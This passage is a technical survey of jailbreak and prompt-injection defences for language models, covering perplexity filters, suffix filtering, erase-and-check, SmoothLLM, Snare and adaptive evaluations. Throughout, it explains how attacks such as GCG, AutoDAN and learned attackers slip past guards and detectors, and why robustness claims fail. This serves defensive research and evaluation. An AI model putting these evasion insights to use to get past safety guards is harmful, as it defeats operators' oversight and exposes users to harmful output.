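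A model trained to resist one learning attacker can still be highly vulnerable to another. Two other projects, LSA and MAGIC, each trained chat models against an attacker that was learning at the same time. When Qi and colleagues ran DARWIN's attacker against four of the released models, it succeeded on 92 to 100% of requests, within 60 queries per request. They did not test whether attackers from LSA or MAGIC could adapt to DARWIN's guard. A cross-play table with attackers from several projects would be a much harder test than one with attackers only from the guard's own training.

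## Suffix filters and provable guarantees

A guard trained against one attacker may still fail against another. Some defences depend less on the attacks used in training because they rely on how a suffix looks or where it appears. GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, so a filter can search for unlikely text. A suffix comes at the end of a prompt, so a guard can remove the end and check what remains. Other defences rely on the fact that many suffixes stop working when a few characters change. Some of these methods have provable guarantees, but the proofs rest on very different assumptions.

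### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter flags a prompt of $n$ tokens if its average negative log-probability under a language model exceeds a threshold $T$:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) > T$$

In a long prompt, this average can hide a short stretch of gibberish. If 180 ordinary tokens average 3 and a 20-token suffix averages 8, the whole prompt averages 3.5, which may look normal. A windowed filter computes the average over short stretches and flags the prompt if any of them exceeds the threshold. A window covering just the suffix would average 8.

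Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both filters on five chat models in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), using ten-token windows. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity found in any unattacked AdvBench request. At most 1% of GCG prompts passed the plain filter and none passed the windowed one. But on average the plain filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. In the first section's worked example, the windowed filter would block about 880 of the 9,900 benign prompts, compared with 99 for the guard. Jain and colleagues suggest sending suspicious prompts to a further defence instead of rejecting them. According to the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), Alon and Kamfonas (2023) also found that perplexity can produce many false positives when used alone.

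Jain and colleagues then added a perplexity penalty to GCG's loss to see whether an attacker could evade the filter. The search struggled to lower perplexity while keeping the attack effective. At the strongest penalty they tried before the attack became useless, only 20% of the prompts passed the windowed filter. They attributed this to the weakness of text search at the time. Two later papers, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) and *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), report that attacks optimised against perplexity filters can get past them.

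Attacks that produce readable text can get past a perplexity filter without targeting it. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, report that a perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna-13B from 71% to 9% but left AutoDAN's unchanged at 49%, and that it made no difference to AutoDAN on their other two models either. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a filter for prompt injections likewise worked extremely well on an attack that wrote unreadable text but poorly on one that wrote readable text.

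Perplexity filters may miss even token-level attacks. When Howe and colleagues ran BEAST on 21 examples from their spam and harmlessness tasks, it raised the average perplexity in only 9 and the maximum perplexity in only 2. Perplexity also varied so much between ordinary examples that any threshold would have caused many errors.

### Adversarial Suffix Filtering

Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, replaced the perplexity score with a trained classifier. Their system, ASF, processes each prompt in three steps:

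1. A segmentation model splits the prompt into sentence-like pieces, without relying on punctuation.
2. A classifier based on BERT labels each piece as ordinary text or part of a suffix.
3. ASF treats a single flagged piece between two ordinary ones as a mistake. It then deletes the remaining flagged pieces.

The protected model receives the text that ASF doesn't delete. ASF doesn't check whether a request is harmful, so the protected model still has to refuse harmful ones. An operator can configure ASF to raise a warning instead of deleting text.

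Khachaturov and Mullins trained the classifier on 419,429 suffixes from GCG and AmpleGCG, attached to ordinary instructions. On held-out pieces, the classifier had an F1 score of 98.4%. To test the whole system, they generated 20 suffixes per harmful request and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked.

| Protected model | Attack | ASR without ASF | ASR with ASF |
|---|---|---|---|
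| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AmpleGCG | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AmpleGCG-Plus | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | AmpleGCG | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4 | AmpleGCG-Plus | 18.4% | 3.9% |

The abstract reports a remaining success rate below 4%, but this figure excludes GPT-3.5. ASF removed the suffix completely in 76.4% of cases. In one failure, it left two ordinary-looking words of the suffix, which were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5. In 2.9% of cases, it deleted the whole prompt. Changes in scores on ordinary benchmarks ranged from a 0.8% gain to a 5.1% loss.

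The test suffixes came from the same family of generators as the training suffixes, and none targeted the BERT classifier. Small classifiers can be easy to attack directly. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, trained DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, to recognise harmful prompts. It detected every harmful prompt in their test set, but a GCG attack that added 12 tokens reduced its detection rate to zero.

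### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues found a way to make the same classifier resist any suffix up to a chosen length. Their procedure, erase-and-check, removes up to $d$ tokens from the end of the input, one at a time, and runs the classifier on every shortened version as well as the original. It flags the input if the classifier flags any version. Let $F(x)$ be 1 if the base filter flags $x$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $x_{-i}$ be $x$ without its last $i$ tokens. Then

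$$E_d(x) = \max_{0 \le i \le d} F(x_{-i})$$

The guarantee is that if the base filter flags a harmful prompt $P$ on its own, erase-and-check flags $P \oplus s$ for every suffix $s$ of at most $d$ tokens. The proof is short:

1. Let $\ell$ be the length of $s$, so $\ell \le d$.
2. Removing the last $\ell$ tokens of $P \oplus s$ leaves exactly $P$.
3. So $P$ is one of the versions that the procedure checks, and $E_d(P \oplus s) \ge F(P) = 1$.

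The proof holds whatever the suffix contains, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet and attackers who know every detail of the defence. It does assume that the suffix stays separate from the prompt. If the tokeniser merges the prompt's last letters with the suffix's first ones, no shortened version is exactly $P$. Erasing characters instead of tokens would avoid this but take more checks.

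Measuring the guarantee requires no attacks, because the certified detection rate is the base filter's detection rate on plain harmful prompts. This rate was 92% on the 520 AdvBench requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 held-out requests from the same benchmark with DistilBERT.

### The cost of checking every version

For $d = 20$, the filter has to run 21 times, and each run is another chance of a false positive. If each check wrongly flags 1% of benign texts and the errors are independent, the combined false positive rate is

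$$1 - 0.99^{21} \approx 19\%$$

The errors are usually correlated, because neighbouring versions differ by a single token and a filter that passes one will probably pass the next. If all 21 verdicts always agreed, the rate would stay at 1%. But shortening a prompt can also create new errors, for example by cutting "How do I kill a frozen Python process" to "How do I kill".

Kumar and colleagues dealt with this by training DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts labelled "safe" and by instructing Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a request was short and incomplete. With up to 20 tokens erased, the DistilBERT version flagged about 2% of safe prompts and the Llama 2 version about 3%. However, these prompts were easy. ChatGPT wrote them on subjects such as solar energy and Halloween folklore, and they averaged about 14 tokens, so many would run out before the twentieth removal. Longer or more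 ambiguous prompts would probably cause more false positives.

The suffix version of erase-and-check gives no protection against a prefix. To cover text added anywhere, the procedure has to try removing every block of up to $d$ tokens. If the attacker can scatter separate tokens through the prompt, the procedure has to try removing every possible set of up to $d$ tokens. For an attacked input of 100 tokens, the number of checks grows as follows.

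| Where the attacker can add up to 20 tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block, anywhere | 1,811 |
| As separate tokens, anywhere | About $7 \times 10^{20}$ |

With DistilBERT and short test prompts, covering one block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt, while covering six scattered tokens took 28 seconds.

Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions. This detected more than 90% of prompts with GCG suffixes, but it loses the guarantee, which depends on checking the original prompt. A 30% sample includes that prompt only 30% of the time. The other detections came from nearby versions, and the test suffixes targeted only the base classifier. An attacker who optimised against the nearby versions too might evade detection much more often.

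The guarantee depends on flagging the input on a single positive verdict. Kumar and colleagues proved that a majority vote over the same versions could not certify any suffix longer than $d/2$, because the attacker could influence too many of the votes. The single-verdict rule is acceptable because the certificate only has to cover harmful prompts made to look harmless. Few people would add text to a harmless prompt to make it look harmful.

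### SmoothLLM

Majority voting can also protect the chat model itself, as in *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023). SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of the prompt, randomly changes $q$% of the characters in each, and gets an answer to every copy. A judge decides which answers are jailbreaks. SmoothLLM then returns a random answer from the majority, with ties going to the safe answers.

If each altered copy has a probability $\alpha$ of producing a safe answer, the defence succeeds with probability

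$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

Voting over ten copies gives a success probability of 99.4% when $\alpha$ is 0.8 but only 15% when $\alpha$ is 0.3, so it can't make up for a weak defence.

Calculating $\alpha$ requires knowing how many of the changed characters fall in the suffix, which is simple combinatorics, and whether that many changes stop the attack. For the second, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is "k-unstable": the jailbreak fails whenever at least $k$ of the suffix's characters change. SmoothLLM's guarantee therefore depends on a property of the attack, whereas erase-and-check's depends only on the base filter. A suffix that survived such changes would be outside SmoothLLM's guarantee.

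Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption with GCG and PAIR attacks on Llama-2 and Vicuna. The attacks' success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but didn't reach zero. For GCG on Llama-2 with randomly chosen characters replaced, their fitted curve levels off at 1.3%. They propose a weaker assumption, that an attack with at least $k$ changed characters succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. In their example with $k = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, ten copies are typically enough for a 95% chance of a successful defence. This assumption is more realistic, but $\varepsilon$ is measured on existing attacks, and they assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence.

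In Robey and colleagues' experiments, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama-2 to below 1% on both, but it only halved PAIR's on Vicuna and GPT-4. It also made the models less useful. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama-2's accuracy on PIQA fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues reduced this loss with a variant that answers the original prompt unless the judge labels the answers to all the copies as jailbreaks. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues for replacing the random characters with changes that preserve the prompt's meaning.

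The random edits also prevent an attacker from computing gradients through SmoothLLM. Robey and colleagues therefore optimised suffixes against a differentiable imitation of it, but these worked no better on the real system than ordinary GCG suffixes. The defence may be strong, or the imitation may have been too inaccurate, a common difficulty when a defence masks gradients. SmoothLLM is more clearly weak against readable attacks such as AutoDAN. In tests by Du and colleagues, it lowered AutoDAN's success rate only from 61% to 60% on Qwen-2.5-7B and from 49% to 46% on Vicuna-13B, though the rate fell from 29% to 7% on Llama-3-8B.

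### Voting on a few tokens at a time

Random masking can give a guarantee without assuming that attacks are fragile. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, keep $k$ randomly chosen tokens of the user's $N$ and hide the rest. They repeat this many times and take a vote. If the attacker has changed $r$ of the tokens, the probability that a vote sees none of them is

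$$P_0 = \binom{N-r}{k} \bigg/ \binom{N}{k}$$

The attack does not change those votes. So if a share $p$ of the votes was for "harmful" before the attack, at least $p - (1 - P_0)$ still is afterwards, and the verdict is certain to hold if this lower bound exceeds one half.

This condition is hard to meet. Suppose the attacker changes 20 tokens out of 100. If each vote keeps three tokens, $P_0$ is 0.508 and $p$ must exceed 99.2%, so the classifier would have to recognise a harmful request almost perfectly from three of its tokens. If each vote keeps four, $P_0$ is 0.403 and no value of $p$ is high enough.

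Cheng and colleagues give a weaker condition, which for two labels amounts to $p > 1 - P_0$, but it isn't sufficient. With $p = 0.9$ and $P_0 = 0.5$, the condition holds, but an attacker who flipped every vote whose input included a changed token could cut the share of "harmful" votes to 40%. Their experimental results don't depend on this formula. After they fine-tuned Llama-3 to work with partly hidden prompts, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on benign prompts.

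### Snare

Snare, Du and colleagues' own defence, changes the protected model to frustrate the search for a suffix. They chose 100 rare "trap" tokens and fine-tuned a small set of added weights with four special loss terms, which

- make a random suffix look better to the attacker when it contains a trap token;
- tilt the gradients so that a search tends to pick trap tokens;
- keep the model unlikely to comply when a trap token is present;
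- make it give a harmless answer without refusal phrases in that case, so that an attack which only looks for refusals stops too early.

A fifth term preserves ordinary performance. An attacker's search should then either stall or end in a suffix containing trap tokens, which the operator can recognise.

Du and colleagues report that the success rate fell from 53% to 1% across five attacks and three models, but they exclude any jailbreak that the trap tokens make traceable. Of 1,500 attempts, 124 (8.3%) produced harmful answers, and tracing identified 109 of them. The success rate is therefore 1% if the operator blocks traceable prompts before the model answers, and 8.3% if the operator only logs them. One attack accounts for 91 of the traced jailbreaks. For the other four attacks, tracing identified 18 out of 33. On benign text, tracing wrongly flagged an average of 0.2% of inputs for Qwen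 and Llama and 5% for Vicuna.

The adaptive tests used only GCG on Qwen-2.5-7B. The attack never succeeded, even when the attacker knew every trap token, avoided them all and ran for 4,000 steps. But GCG is a weak attack on this model, with a success rate of only 28% without any defence. JSAA, a random-search attack, had a success rate of 94% without the defence and still had an untraced success rate of 5% with it. An adaptive version of JSAA would have been a harder test.

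Snare also benefits when attackers don't read the model's answers. AutoDAN counts any answer without a refusal as a success, and Snare made 96 to 100% of AutoDAN's reported successes false. An attacker who read the answers would know to keep searching.

### Fewer suffixes or a harder search?

The GCG runs don't show whether Snare removed most of the harmful suffixes or just made them harder to find. The attacker's average loss was still falling, from 1.19 at 1,000 steps to 0.95 at 4,000, and Du and colleagues describe a rough loss surface on which the search keeps changing direction.

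Suffixes optimised on other models are better evidence, because finding them doesn't depend on a search through the defended model. Du and colleagues optimised suffixes on the original models, and their success rate fell to zero on the Snare versions. If Snare had only disrupted the search, many of those suffixes should still have worked. But any fine-tuning might break them, so the experiment needs a comparison with a model fine-tuned for an unrelated purpose.

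For very short suffixes, a tester could score every possible suffix instead of searching for a good one. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so scoring every one-token suffix for a request would take about half as many model runs as a standard GCG attack. This would give the exact lowest loss, and comparing it before and after fine-tuning would show whether the best attack of that length had really become weaker. For longer suffixes, the most convincing evidence would be a success rate that stays low as attackers use several unrelated methods and far more computation.

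### What the certificates leave out

A certificate for erase-and-check covers only harmful prompts that the base filter already detects. With the Llama 2 filter, 8% of AdvBench requests have no protection. The unprotected share could be much larger on varied content. With Llama Guard as the base filter, it would average 40.5% across public benchmarks, based on the miss rate that *ExpGuard* reports.

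The guarantees also don't cover paraphrases. A reworded request is a new prompt, and erase-and-check is certain to catch it only if the base filter does. Rewording changes most of the tokens, so $P_0$ for random masking is close to zero. SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes a fragile suffix, and a paraphrase may not have one.

Long readable prompts are a problem for erase-and-check even when they contain the original request word for word. Covering up to 400 tokens of text added at the end would take 401 checks. If each check had a 1% false positive rate and errors were independent, the method would flag about 98% of benign prompts. Many handwritten jailbreaks also put text both before and after the request, which requires far more checks.

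Some researchers have tried to certify a whole region of harmful meaning instead of a set of edits. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, collected the internal representations of 10,000 toxic texts in each of three classifiers and drew boxes around them. The last layer of each classifier computes a weighted sum $w^\top x + b$ and turns it into a score. If a box runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$ in dimension $i$, the lowest sum inside it is

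$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b$$

If even this corner scores above the threshold, the classifier flags everything in the box. No box passed for any classifier. These failures don't prove that an attack exists, because the failing corner may not correspond to any real text, and Kezins and colleagues can't convert it back into a prompt. A pass would guarantee that the classifier flags every point inside the box, but an attacker's text could still produce a representation outside it.

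## Why robustness against adaptive attackers is hard to establish

One successful attack shows that a guard isn't robust, but to show that it is, a developer would have to rule out every attack it is meant to withstand. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this asymmetry for image classifiers, and it applies equally to guards. A certificate such as the one for erase-and-check can rule out a defined set of attacks, but most guards have no certificate, so their developers point to attacks that failed. Those failures don't establish robustness, because the search may have missed a text that would have succeeded.

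Ordinary testing does little to distinguish these explanations. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a few hundred random samples are often enough to estimate average performance, but the worst case is usually impossible to compute exactly. A system that fails on one input in a billion has a 99.9% chance of passing a million random tests, but an attacker needs to find only one failing input.

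### Masked gradients

A defence masks its gradients when they no longer lead an attacker towards inputs that cause mistakes, even though such inputs still exist. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers from a 2018 machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine had claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

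The masking had three causes:

- A step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, makes the gradient wrong or leaves it undefined.
- Random changes to the input or the network make the gradient from any single run unreliable.
- A very long chain of computation makes the gradient shrink towards zero or grow without limit.

Attackers can work around each of these, for example by averaging the gradient over many random draws. One defence randomly resized and padded every image. Its developers had said it was computationally impossible for an attack to cover many more of the random choices. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging the gradient, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

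Masking can also make minimax training less effective. A defence called thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers designed a search over these codes to serve as the inner attack. The trained network classified 80% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under that attack, but only 30% under the attack that Athalye and colleagues built. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%. The encoding had weakened the inner attack, so the network trained on easier examples, and the developers then used the same weak attack to measure its robustness.

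Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- An attack without gradients does better than one with them.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds successful attacks that the gradient search misses.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

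Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Its accuracy was 67% on images optimised on a different network but 80% under the direct attack, which should have been stronger.

A defence can pass all five checks on the gradient obfuscation checklist and still have masked gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers had begun to treat the checklist as a sufficient test, and argues that it misses some cases of masking in defences that add random noise to the network.

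The signs of gradient masking are harder to interpret for text. Even unmasked gradients predict the effect of replacing a whole token poorly, so a gradient-free attack may beat GCG on a guard that masks nothing. Some guards also paraphrase the input, vote over randomly edited copies, or write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. These steps may improve the guard, but because they are random or non-differentiable, they also make a failed GCG run much weaker evidence of robustness.

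### Adaptive tests that were too weak

By 2020, nearly all new defences for image classifiers came with an adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen published defences, most of which their developers had tested adaptively, and circumvented all of them. They needed only existing techniques, which the developers had applied badly in their own tests.

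A common mistake was to optimise attacks for something other than success. One defence had a separate detector for each class of image, and an attack had to fool both the main classifier and the detector for whichever class the classifier chose. The developers' attack tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes, although it needed to fool only one of them. Tramèr and colleagues picked one wrong class at a time and targeted only its detector. With the false positive rate fixed at 5%, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. They had initially expected this defence to survive because its developers seemed to have done everything right.

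A test of a guarded chat system can go wrong in the same way if the attack search optimises only for a "safe" verdict from the guardrail, without checking whether the protected model complies.

Comparing an adaptive attack with an ordinary one can show that the adaptive attack was too weak. Another of the thirteen defences mixed each image with random others before classifying it. Its accuracy was 63.4% against an attacker who ignored the defence and about 57% in the developers' adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues considered this gap suspiciously small, because knowing the defence should help an attacker a great deal. When they included the mixing step in the attack, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% for the model without the defence.

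Mistakes in code can have the same effect. In one case, the developers' version of projected gradient descent lacked a standard step that normalises the gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) also stresses that adaptive evaluations can contain bugs and that testers have to test their attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues also warn against reusing their attacks as a standard test, arguing that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. With text, for example, a perplexity filter blocks most GCG suffixes but does nothing against AutoDAN's readable prompts.

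### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues applied these lessons to defences for language models. They tested twelve against jailbreaks or prompt injections, using the benchmarks from the original papers where they could. For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work from four kinds:

- a gradient-based search, which was GCG and which they used only on RPO;
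- an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, which received the methods section of the paper describing the defence;
- an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts using feedback from the target;
- people taking part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

| Type of defence | Success rate of the automated attacks |
|---|---|
| Text added to the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching at least 95%, RPO 96% and 98% |
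| Training on attacks | StruQ 100%, Circuit Breakers 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Separate detectors | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | DataSentinel bypassed in every case, MELON 95% |

The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero. For example, the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time.

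Nasr and colleagues tested RPO, which puts a safe suffix in the protected model's prompt, and found success rates of 96% for GCG and 98% for an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues, who developed RPO, had also run GCG directly against it in their own adaptive test, but reported success rates of 1% on Vicuna and zero on Llama-2. The gap is surprising because GCG was one of the attacks RPO was trained against. Nasr and colleagues used HarmBench, where RPO had always done worse, but the benchmark alone is unlikely to explain a 95-point difference. The strength of the search and the choice of protected model may also matter.

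In tests of DataSentinel, the prompt-injection detector with a minimax objective, the attacker had a harder goal than in most tests. The attacker had to evade the detector and also make the protected model perform a different task, such as spam detection instead of sentiment analysis. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

MELON runs an agent twice, the second time without the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times. On Llama-3.3-70B, the evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about this check and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how MELON worked. An evaluation that kept the design secret would therefore have underestimated the attack's success rate by 19 percentage points.

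People did better than the automated search when Nasr and colleagues compared them in a competition with 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries each. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The competition is therefore strong evidence that the automated search misses attacks, but weak evidence that a typical expert would do better.

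### How far the detector results apply to guards

Of the twelve defences, the four detectors are the closest to guardrail models. The next table shows the results of using each one to protect an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column is the share of all AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed.

| Detector | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Tasks completed |
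|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks and was the most resistant to the adaptive search. But the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it, so part of its resistance probably comes from blocking too much. The fixed attacks were even less informative when GPT-5 Mini ran the agent, because they never succeeded, with or without a detector. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time with no detector, 75% with PromptGuard and 49% with PIGuard.

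Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computation because they wanted to know whether a defence works, rather than how hard it is to break. Athalye and colleagues similarly argue that a defence is no more robust if generating an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. This is a sensible standard for a claim of robustness, but an operator who can suspend accounts may still care about the number of queries. PIGuard raised the median number of queries from 13 to 46. The real increase is probably larger, since the medians leave out scenarios where the search never succeeded, but 46 queries would not put off a determined attacker.

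The automated search received each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. An attacker can get this score from a detector with public weights by running it privately, but not from a proprietary service such as Google's Model Armor if the service reveals only a verdict. The success rate might then be lower than 90%, though the human participants got past the detectors without seeing confidence scores.

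Nasr and colleagues tested all four detectors on prompt injections, which is the biggest limitation for this topic. Many of the successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful, so a detector could catch them only by also flagging a lot of ordinary business text. A request for harmful help usually has to convey what the attacker wants, so a content guard has more evidence to detect. The 71 to 94% success rates therefore don't apply directly to guards that screen harmful requests.

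Other evidence suggests that those guards are vulnerable too. DARWIN's attacker got 99.7% of HarmBench requests past Qwen3Guard (see the section on learned attackers). *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) reports that, in tests on harmful content, training cut the success of held-out attacks on a guard from 75% to about 1%, but a search guided by the guard's score still beat the trained guard on 47 of 50 items.

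### Robust only to the attacks used in training

Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure of StruQ, Circuit Breakers and MetaSecAlign to training on attacks that were fixed in advance or too weak. In their view, adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when the defender optimises the attacks inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack used in training.

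The evidence for this view comes from image classifiers. Of the nine defences Athalye and colleagues studied, the two that did not rely on masked gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained against projected gradient descent classified 47% of images correctly under the new attacks, which did not contradict its developers' claims. It also passed all five checks for masked gradients. But training with one measure of pixel changes gave only limited protection against an attacker who used another.

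For guards, this supports running GCG against the current classifier in every round, as Howe and colleagues did. It also fits their finding that robustness to adversarial suffixes did not reliably extend to adversarial tokens at the start of the text.

However, optimising an inner attack during training is not enough by itself, since RPO and DataSentinel both did so and failed. RPO selected new attacks only about ten times and could adjust only a 20-token suffix, so the search may have been too brief or the defence too limited. DataSentinel could change more of its defence because it fine-tuned the detector's weights, but the learned attacker probably found wordings that DataSentinel's gradient-based inner attack had not produced.

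### Fixed tests and poor starting points

*AEGIS*, the first section's paper on defensive and permissive versions of Llama Guard, includes a typical fixed test. Ghosh and colleagues used 30 prompts from TAP and appended 20 GCG suffixes to ten toxic requests. They had optimised the suffixes on Llama 2, Vicuna, Gemma and other open models, then transferred them to the guards.

| Guard | TAP success rate | GCG success rate |
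|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 66.7% | 0% |
| Llama Guard, fine-tuned on the *AEGIS* data | 33.3% | 0% |
| NeMo-43B | 88.9% | 0% |
| NeMo-43B, fine-tuned on the *AEGIS* data | 0% | 0% |

The GCG column can't show whether the fine-tuning helped, because the suffixes also failed against both original models. It also doesn't show that the models resist GCG, because Ghosh and colleagues could not craft a suffix for NeMo-43B itself, and they tested Llama Guard, whose weights are public, only with suffixes made for other models.

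The TAP results are more useful, since there was room for improvement and both guards improved. But the sample is small, possibly fewer than 30 prompts, since a rate of 88.9% isn't possible with 30 and all four rates are multiples of one ninth. Many of the successful attacks also made the guard produce nonsense, repeated tokens or nothing, rather than a "safe" verdict. An operator could stop those attacks by blocking anything that doesn't get a clear "safe".

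Optimising directly against the defended model can still miss serious weaknesses. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) tested StruQ and SecAlign, which fine-tune a chat model to ignore instructions hidden in its data. Standard GCG had given success rates near zero. Yang and colleagues ran the same algorithm against versions of the model saved during fine-tuning, from the earliest to the last, and began each search with the suffix that had worked on the previous version. The success rate rose as high as 100% for StruQ and 96% for SecAlign. BEAST, another attack algorithm, improved from zero to 80% in the same way.

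In these cases, fine-tuning had made harmful suffixes harder to find but had not removed them. The section on provable guarantees raised this possibility about Snare. Real attackers don't usually have the saved versions, but Yang and colleagues showed that attackers without them could exploit the same weaknesses. For example, some universal suffixes from the audit also worked on a separately released model with a newer version of SecAlign.

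The audit covered chat models, not guards, but a developer could run the same audit on any adversarially trained guard. Howe and colleagues saved a copy of their classifiers after every round, so the material for such an audit exists.

### Zero failures and repeated tries

Suppose a guard catches all 100 attacked prompts in a test. If its true miss rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{100}$. The highest miss rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

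$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 3\%$$

If a guardrail has zero misses in $n$ trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about $3/n$. To claim a rate below 0.1%, a developer therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a miss. With 30 trials, as in the TAP test if it used every prompt, the exact limit is 9.5%.

This calculation applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the test prompts. If all 100 prompts carried GCG suffixes, the 3% limit covers other suffixes from the same GCG procedure, but not paraphrases or suffixes optimised against the guard after the test.

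Attackers can also try again. If each try has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. A guardrail that blocks all 100 single attempts in a test could still have a miss rate of 3%. At that rate, an attacker would succeed on 26% of requests with ten independent tries at each, and on 95% with 100 tries.

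A guard's average miss rate doesn't determine how many requests get through after repeated tries, because real tries are not independent. Suppose a guard misses 1% of attacked prompts on average. If every request has the same independent 1% chance of getting through on each try, 63% of requests get through within 100 tries. If 1% of requests always get through and the rest never do, the figure stays at 1% however many tries the attacker makes. For tries that don't adapt to the defence, real systems usually lie somewhere between these extremes. An attacker who learns from each failure could exceed the success rate calculated for independent tries.

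Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, measured the effect on two chat models. They ran 300 harmful HarmBench requests once each as fixed prompts, then gave an attacker model up to ten tries at each. The self-reminder defence adds a safety instruction after the user's message, and spotlighting tells the model to treat the message as data. The layered defence does both and has the model reread its answer in a separate context, much as an output guard would. The third column below is calculated by applying the formula for ten independent tries to the fixed-prompt rate.

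| Model and defence | ASR, fixed prompt | Predicted ASR, ten independent tries | Measured ASR, up to ten adaptive tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 34.0% | 98% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, spotlighting | 20.3% | 90% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layered | 9.7% | 64% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 21.7% | 91% | 47.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, self-reminder | 8.0% | 57% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, spotlighting | 7.0% | 52% | 31.3% |
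| Llama-3.1-8B, layered | 4.0% | 34% | 11.7% |

Every measured rate is below the prediction, so some requests must get through much more easily than others. The rates are still two to five times those for fixed prompts. On Llama, the fixed prompts showed no significant difference between the self-reminder and spotlighting, but attacks allowed ten tries succeeded almost twice as often against spotlighting. An operator who relied on the fixed test could easily have picked the weaker defence.

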